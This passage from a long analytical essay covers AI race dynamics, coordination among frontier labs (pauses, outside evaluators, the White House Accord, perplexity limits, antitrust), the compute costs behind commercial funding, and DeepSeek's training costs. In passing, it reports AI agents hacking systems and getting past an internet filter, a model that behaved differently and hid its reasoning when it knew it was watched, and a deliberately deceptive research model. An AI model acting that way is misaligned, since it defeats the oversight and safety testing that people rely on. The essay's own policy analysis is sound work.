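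The most important omission is the power the winner could gain over everyone else. In the models of Gan, Polborn, Jensen and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh, the only disaster is one that harms all the developers, and it makes no difference to anyone else which company wins or what it does afterward. If the winner used its AI to take over a government, the outcome would count as a success, provided the company kept control of the AI.

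This makes a single developer look better than it should. With *N* = 1, Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 0.25% a month, the same as for three developers under a common rule. In the model, either a monopoly or a rule that binds several companies would therefore reduce the risk to 6%. Anyone worried about AI-enabled coups would have a strong reason to prefer the rule, but the model doesn't account for that risk. It also leaves out the government that would have to enforce the rule, and the risk that this government would abuse its control over the companies.

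## Whether the few leading developers have coordinated in practice

In Gan's model, developers that promise to slow down have a reason to break the promise unless something binds them to it. The leading developers have made many promises, mostly about testing their models and reporting what they find. In September 2026 the heads of four of them agreed that AI should advance more slowly, but by early December they had announced no shared limit on how fast any of them could develop it.

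### Shared tests and separate safety plans

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which large AI companies work together on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, one of the five developers at the frontier by compute, is not among them. Members jointly fund independent research and have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, but they have published few details of the arrangement. Felstead, a legal researcher, thinks the Forum is suited to agreeing on general principles and exchanging some information, while direct deals between developers could include binding commitments.

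OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated directly in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, so the tests couldn't have stopped a dangerous release.

Developers also made promises to governments around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. By the next summit, in Paris, more than 16 had committed to follow safety and security plans, according to Anthropic, which wanted governments to enforce transparency about those plans. Each company writes its own plan, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that each also grades its own models and can change its danger levels whenever it likes. The plans are therefore similar but separate promises, and a company can weaken its own without breaking an agreement with anyone else.

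### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Two of the leading developers have since made their rules depend on what competitors do. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

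Both changes can reasonably be defended. If a reckless rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a careful company that stops may lose its influence without making anyone much safer. But the changes weaken the promises when competition is closest. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have the lead that would oblige it to pause. OpenAI's clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for another, much as players in the experimental race copied opponents who chose Unsafe.

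Neither clause requires a company to be less careful. Later in 2026, Anthropic delayed a training run even though it said it was in a close race. The changes show what the companies were willing to promise, but the companies sometimes did more than that.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and its results

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face. He also worried that AI was speeding up its own development. He warned that within six to twelve months, agents with the wrong goals might be able to take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability.

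The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so.

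Miller reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less keen. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied the whole industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model.

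The promise about evaluators has produced the clearest result. In October, six people from METR started work inside Anthropic with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can remove a few defined kinds of information, and METR may publicly challenge the removals. These terms probably weren't easy to get, since Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

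OpenAI had promised a matching scheme but had not yet started it when METR began its work at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access, and those in the lowest tier need permission to publish.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The American Conservative questions METR's independence because part of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Those ties are a reason to want a second evaluator with the same access, though they don't show that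 METR's findings are biased.

Evaluators could eventually make coordination easier, because a company is more likely to hold back if it can check that its rivals are doing the same. For that to work, evaluators would need similar access at every frontier developer, since METR's work at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic but not the other way around.

### What the White House Accord requires

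The White House Accord covers more companies than the promises about outside evaluators do. President Trump signed it on 29 September with representatives of all five frontier developers (Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and their main chip supplier, Nvidia, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

The text runs to a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

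- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and ensure that they don't hack into systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet to set safety standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document specifies no common auditor or testing method, so a good report might mean different things at different companies. The Accord is voluntary, and a company could keep all four commitments while developing AI as fast as it could.

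METR's work at Anthropic fits the third commitment, although Anthropic's promise to bring in evaluators predates the Accord. The government's next step is a report on AI's risks and opportunities by a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group has 120 days from early October, so the report is due around early February 2027. The Accord acknowledges that its commitments might later become law.

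### The pauses of 2026

If the companies were coordinating on speed, they would probably pause together, or at least make their pauses depend on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work twice between August and November.

| Company and month | What it held back | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning and its largest planned training run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face; signs that its model Astra was very good at hacking | Two weeks for the first; the large run resumed on 28 August |
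| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got past an internet filter | No end date announced |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

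*Pretraining* is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Reinforcement learning* comes afterwards and rewards the model for doing tasks well. The details of OpenAI's August pause come from its *Path to Astra* (2026), and those of Anthropic's pause come from its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India linked the September pause to the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

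The first three pauses each followed trouble at the company that paused, and none was conditional on a rival's actions. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their work at about the same time in August, but tests of their models' hacking skills had gone wrong at both companies, which explains the timing more simply than an agreement would.

A pause doesn't necessarily mean that a company solved the problem. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

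Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain as a reaction. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to better protect its model's weights and improve alignment before it began. Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model to research more capable ones during the model's first 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

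Outsiders have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. Anthropic probably didn't invent the delay, because the prospectus it filed in October also mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The article questions whether the delay was much of a sacrifice, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. But those models had already been through pretraining, and a late start to pretraining would affect products some months later, so their release doesn't show that the delay was false.

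Rivals gave little sign of slowing down in response to Anthropic's delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But release dates are weak evidence about training, because a company could slow its next training run while still releasing models it had finished. Anthropic made its delay widely known only on 30 November, so it is too early to tell whether anyone will follow.

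The four pauses look like separate decisions. They show that a frontier developer can pause for a few weeks and remain competitive, but they provide little evidence that having few competitors helps developers pause together.

### Copying without an agreement

Companies copy one another's safety measures, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When someone chooses a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

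This could explain why OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's evaluators so quickly. Having only a few developers also helps, because the same researchers are choosing among the same few employers. But Amodei admits that his strategy works better for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even the best current practices are far from good enough.

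So far the companies have copied measures such as outside evaluation, which requires giving up some secrecy, more readily than delays, because a delay could make them fall behind. Recruits can ask a company to accept evaluators, but if it slows down to please them, it may have a weaker model to offer recruits the following year.

### An attempt to agree on a measure

A common limit needs a common way to measure progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure called *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, or *token*. Its logarithm, which researchers also call *loss*, is:

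log perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in a test text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower result. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports Pachocki's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, as the formula does, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

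Pachocki says that powerful skills in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8, or about 45%. He expects further abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to go below an agreed figure until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible condition is a better replacement for today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would take effect.

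The figures aren't directly comparable between companies, because each tests its models on different text. Perplexity also misses some kinds of progress. Letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable without lowering its perplexity, and Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could use either method to keep making its model more capable while staying within a perplexity limit. OpenAI's August pause was in reinforcement learning, so such a limit would not have required it.

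Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote his article as a reply to Pachocki. Twelve days after OpenAI published its figures, Anthropic published its own and said it was eager to work on shared measures. These disclosures are more substantial than an endorsement of a slowdown, because both companies revealed information they usually keep secret. Pachocki acknowledged that his figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

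Developers may take much longer to agree on an actual limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has taken OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, and predicts that the company will find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree. If only two developers cooperated, they would still have to worry about the other three.

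### What competition law allows

An agreement to obey such a limit might also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on deals between competitors, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, which means that good intentions are no defence. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, by asking whether the agreements help competition more than they harm it.

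Felstead thinks courts would probably accept most safety cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing incident reports. Companies could face legal trouble if they also exchanged release dates or prices, or agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers. The hardest case is a joint pause, because companies that agree to delay their models are agreeing to restrict output.

He applies this to a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*. If tests find that a model has dangerous abilities, its developer stops working on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this:

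- If each company decides for itself, without even an implied agreement, there is little risk.
- If they sign a contract to pause together, a court may well treat it as illegal per se.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and one company's failed test obliges the others to stop, the arrangement may still look like a joint restriction. An independent auditor and objective tests would make it easier to defend.
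- If the law requires them to pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

Existing exemptions don't remove the antitrust risk of coordinating. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 keeps joint research from being treated as automatically illegal and lets companies limit the damages they might have to pay. It covers much joint testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but a favourable answer might not prevent a private lawsuit.

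Until December 2024, official guidelines also described collaborations that the government would normally not challenge. One test was whether the participants together had no more than 20% of the market. For research, another was whether at least three independent efforts outside the collaboration could compete with it. A pact among all five frontier developers would probably fail both tests. Coordination is easier to arrange when there are few developers, but competition officials are also more suspicious of their agreements.

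Felstead proposes changing the 1993 law to allow joint pauses that reduce a demonstrated risk, if they are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers. He also favors a draft bill that would exempt information that companies share to reduce the risks of frontier models, modelled on an existing exemption for cyber threats. New government guidelines could help sooner, but a later administration could withdraw them.

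His exemption for pauses would suit a case like Astra, where tests found a particular dangerous ability, but would fit a general speed limit less well. A perplexity threshold is specific, but a company would have to show why crossing it was dangerous. Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, which critics see as permission for a cartel. Holland & Knight warns that companies joining a pacing agreement would also need to consider their duties to shareholders, their trade secrets and state AI laws.

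Antitrust law only partly explains why the companies have no joint limit. It didn't stop Anthropic from keeping its old pledge to pause alone, or make OpenAI write an exception into its safety rules. Both companies more likely acted out of fear of falling behind. A legal requirement would address both that fear and the antitrust problem, and Amodei considers regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down.

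### Whether an American agreement would be enough

Chinese developers would be outside any such agreement, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. The extra year or two he hopes to gain for safety research would use up all of it, unless the lead grew or the Chinese developers slowed down too.

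The lead might shrink more slowly than this arithmetic suggests, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Amodei also wants to widen the lead with chip export controls and stronger action against distillation.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doesn't think this will work. He expects that solving the safety problem will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to make very powerful AI safe. Five American companies could do a lot by themselves if a few months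 of better security and monitoring would remove most of the danger, but not if the work takes ten years.

Trying to slow down while pulling further ahead also makes an agreement with China harder. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model in which the leader would pause but the follower would use the pause to catch up. In the model, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* has already attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Within days, Trump also rejected the idea of slowing down.

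Even two governments willing to coordinate would have trouble checking each other's compliance. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. AI training is also hard to check, because finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Each side could use it to warn the other about an accident, but it would not show how fast the other's AI was advancing.

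## Compute costs as the reason safety-minded labs gave for taking commercial capital

The cost of compute may also have changed what some frontier developers want. OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't careful enough, and DeepMind's founders worried about dangerous AI before most of their field did. All three now depend on commercial capital, and nobody has reached the frontier without it. If only organisations that can promise investors a return can afford enough compute, the barrier may favour developers with commercial motives, or create those motives in developers that didn't have them.

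### OpenAI's search for billions

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit, free from the need to make money for investors. OpenAI says that in early 2017 it began calculating how much compute AGI might take and concluded that it would need billions of dollars a year. Donations fell far short of that. Fortune (2024) reports that the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk, a co-founder, and more than $90 million from everyone else.

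OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to present compute as the cause. But emails from 2017 support it. DatacenterDynamics describes talks about buying Cerebras, which designs unusually large AI chips, possibly through Musk's company Tesla. According to Glitchwire, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that year that exclusive access to Cerebras's hardware would give OpenAI an overwhelming advantage over Google. OpenAI wanted enough compute to build AGI and more than its main rival had.

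Google was hard to match because it owned its data centres. Fortune (2019) explains that corporate labs with their own cloud businesses didn't have to pay market rates for server time, while OpenAI did.

According to OpenAI's published timeline (2024), Musk and the other founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but then disagreed over who would control it. Musk wanted most of the shares and the job of chief executive, and the others refused. They also rejected his offer to merge OpenAI into Tesla. He left the board in early 2018 and reduced his funding.

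### From capped profits to ordinary shares

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the non-profit's control. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to "invest billions of dollars in upcoming years into large-scale cloud compute", as well as in supercomputers and in attracting and keeping talented people. VentureBeat reports that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the non-profit.

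Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called this "merely petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need, and he was right. OpenAI now expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in one year.

The profit cap lasted until 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that it had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Investors were also pressing for change. Two funding rounds had reportedly given them the right to take back up to $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed deadlines to restructure.

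In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Investors received ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

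The Foundation kept more power over safety than a 26% stake would normally give it. It appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. Investors gained uncapped returns but no formal control of safety decisions.

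Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued it and accused Altman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), an advisory jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the case has moved on to competition law, including Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals for compute and technology to shut out rivals.

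### Anthropic's case for building its own models

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried it was not on a path to develop AI safely. They built their own models, rather than starting an institute to study other companies' models, because they believed that leading on safety required working with the most advanced systems. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* gives an example from 2023, when the researcher Evan Hubinger was planning a version of Claude that would deceive its users. His team wanted to see whether ordinary safety training removed the deception, and a model too weak to deceive anyone would be little use for this.

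That choice gave Anthropic the same costs as OpenAI, and it took investment from companies that sell compute. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and may add $20 billion, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud and about $114.5 billion on Google's over the next seven to ten years. It will pay each company roughly three times the maximum that company has agreed to invest.

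OpenAI has a similar arrangement with its suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon provided $50 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026, and Nvidia provided $30 billion. A supplier can afford to invest more when much of the money will return as sales. A developer that plans to buy an enormous amount of compute can therefore raise money more easily than one that plans to grow slowly.

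Amodei described the pressure in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025. The company had reportedly ruled out Saudi investors the year before. He now wanted to seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although he admitted that it would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He hoped to limit the harm by giving these investors no control. Qatar's state investment fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September. The need for capital clearly changed a decision, and Amodei said so to employees before he knew that outsiders would read the memo.

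### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its board, and the trust's five members have no financial stake in the company, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. These arrangements make it hard for investors to force a release by voting out the directors.

Anthropic's founders have more power than either the investors or the Trust. The company's prospectus describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the seven founders decide together how to vote it. They can also overrule the Trust if enough employees agree, as thezvi points out. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not one that specialises in AI safety.

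According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic says it needs to concentrate control and capital in fewer hands to reduce AI's risks. This applies the argument for high compute barriers to a single company. Concentrating control protects the mission from shareholders who care only about profit, but much less from founders who come to care too much about growth. The employees who could help the founders overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust often own shares too.

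The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the prospectus, where Anthropic also warns that it cannot promise to achieve that purpose. The warning means little, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. The voting rights are better evidence because they determine who can hold the company to its purpose.

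### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, instead sold itself to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis later said that Google offered computing power and freed him from having to raise money. The founders had asked for an ethics board and a promise that Google wouldn't use their technology for military purposes.

DeepMind then spent years trying to win more independence, including a legal structure closer to a non-profit's, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Two years later it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined lab now builds Gemini, Google's main AI product. In February 2025, Google dropped its published promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

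DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. It had almost no income from outside Google and did its research on Google's machines, so leaving would have meant finding another owner or a great deal of money. OpenAI and Anthropic kept more control because they raised money from several investors and had their own customers. But DeepMind's founders sold years before a training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cost of training today's frontier models can't fully explain why they sold.

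### Whether the money has weakened safety

People who think commercial capital weakens safety argue that a company with investors to repay and chips to pay for needs steady revenue growth, and that delays threaten that growth. Anthropic's draft prospectus, as described in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, supports part of this argument. The company says that new models drive its revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. It also says safety research competes with model development for money, skilled researchers and compute. Amazon's further $20 billion reportedly depends on Anthropic meeting commercial targets, which gives managers another reason to put sales first.

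Commercial success can also pay for a great deal of safety research. According to The Indian Express, safety received 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. Gan found from Anthropic's accounts that most of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. If research used about 70% of the spending in the first half of 2026 and the sample week was typical, safety research received about $375 million of compute in those six months. That is nearly three times what OpenAI raised in donations in all its years as a non-profit. The 70% is probably too high, because free users and ordinary staff work also used some of the compute, but the true figure would still be far more than most charities could afford.

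Commercial capital helps safety only while the company keeps spending it on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and the company had put products ahead of safety.

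Amodei thinks commercial and safety goals conflict less than they seem to. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he argues that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that the world needs the same kind of models to avoid disaster. He is probably right about many everyday failures, since a bank won't keep paying for a model that invents figures or leaks its customers' data. But the bank has little reason to pay for research on dangers that might appear only in a model two generations later, or on harms that would fall mostly on other people.

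In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit, who owned no shares in the business, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's compute and had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, but a board with full legal control could not enforce its decision once the employees and the main supplier of compute opposed it. The Foundation could face the same opposition if it used its present power to stop a release.

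Anthropic's recent record is more encouraging. Its November delay to pretraining came around the time of its stock-market listing, when a delay could have worried investors. But thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow frontier development alone. He also thinks its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company in that position can delay for some weeks, but would find a year's delay much harder to explain to shareholders.

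These cases don't show how the same organisations would have behaved with patient donors and enough chips. Fear of rivals could explain many of the same decisions. Relying on investors makes that fear harder to ignore, because a company that falls behind may no longer be able to raise money or pay for compute it has already ordered.

### Whether compute was the real reason

One rival explanation for taking commercial capital is the need to pay researchers more. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk to propose a non-profit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works" (Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He was therefore thinking about how to combine a charity with large rewards almost two years before the compute calculations. OpenAI also had to compete for researchers with companies that could offer valuable shares, which a charity cannot.

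Staff pay alone can't explain how much money these companies need today. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Even if each received an average of $1 million a year in cash and shares, the total would be $5.3 billion, about 13% of the company's current annual rate of spending on compute.

The founders may also have wanted to get rich. Fortune (2026) quotes a private note that Brockman wrote in September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The same note describes a chance to "get out from Elon". OpenAI replies that Musk's lawyers chose fragments of Brockman's journal and left out the context, including Musk's own agreement to a for-profit company. A founder may both need billions of dollars for chips and want a billion-dollar stake in the company. Anthropic's founders sold more than 23 million shares in its listing, worth almost $2 billion at the price that Anthropic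 (2026) announced, though one can't tell from the sale what they plan to do with the money.

The cost of compute made OpenAI's founders look for a rich partner, but their wish to keep running OpenAI better explains which one they chose. Merging with Tesla would have given OpenAI a richer parent, and Musk argued that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The other founders turned him down because they didn't want him in charge. Two years later they took Microsoft's money on terms that left the non-profit in control.

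Musk's agreement is strong evidence that the need for compute was real, because he later had strong reason to deny it. But OpenAI needed billions only because its founders wanted to build AGI themselves, preferably before Google. METR and Redwood Research study dangerous behaviour without training frontier models, although they depend on developers for access to them. Organisations that accept this dependence can remain charities, but those that insist on building their own frontier models have so far needed commercial capital, whatever their founders' motives. Cheaper compute would have made it easier for a charity to try building them.

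## What the DeepSeek releases of January 2025 did to incumbent labs

In January 2025 the compute barrier appeared to fall. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with about 150 employees, released models that came close to the best American ones and reported that its main training run cost less than $6 million. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had no outside investors, because the hedge fund High-Flyer had founded and funded it. The American developers' reactions offer some evidence of how incumbents respond when a newcomer seems to overcome the barrier cheaply. The evidence is limited because DeepSeek had far more hardware than the $6 million figure suggested.

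### From the V3 report to the fall in Nvidia's shares

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published on 27 December, describes DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason through problems step by step. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). DeepSeek published the weights of both models.

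The following weekend, DeepSeek's chatbot became the top free app in Apple's App Store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, as *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports. Investors feared that developers would buy fewer chips if they could build good AI with so few.

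But the cost figure had been public for a month. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and said Anthropic had noticed it at the time. He found the fall baffling. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips were already responding to new demand for DeepSeek's models. A cheaper model can attract so many users that total demand for chips rises.

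### What the $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying the hours its H800 chips worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training V3 | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching it to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training after that | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

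DeepSeek's pretraining run used 2,048 chips for just under two months. The company said its reported training cost excluded earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

As an estimate of the run itself, the figure is credible. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb gives the compute needed:

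6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* makes the same calculation and concludes that DeepSeek's numbers are "if anything high" for such a model. Those numbers imply that the chips ran at about 35% of their peak speed, at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's reported token count, which nobody outside the company can verify.

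DeepSeek gave a cost for R1 only in September 2025, when it reported $294,000 in a paper in *Nature*. According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating training data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, for a total of about 147,000 GPU-hours, again at $2 each. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, the model on which R1 was built.

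The hardware cost far more. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800, and shared them with High-Flyer. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. Amodei put the chips at about $1 billion, but he relied partly on SemiAnalysis, so his figure is not independent support. Even if DeepSeek had access to only 25,000 chips, the 2,048 that trained V3 were less than a tenth of them.

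A newcomer with $6 million couldn't have repeated what DeepSeek did. At Amodei's implied price of $20,000 per chip, buying the V3 cluster alone would have cost about $41 million, and the newcomer would still have had to design the model. One of DeepSeek's main innovations, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while answering, took a team several months to develop.

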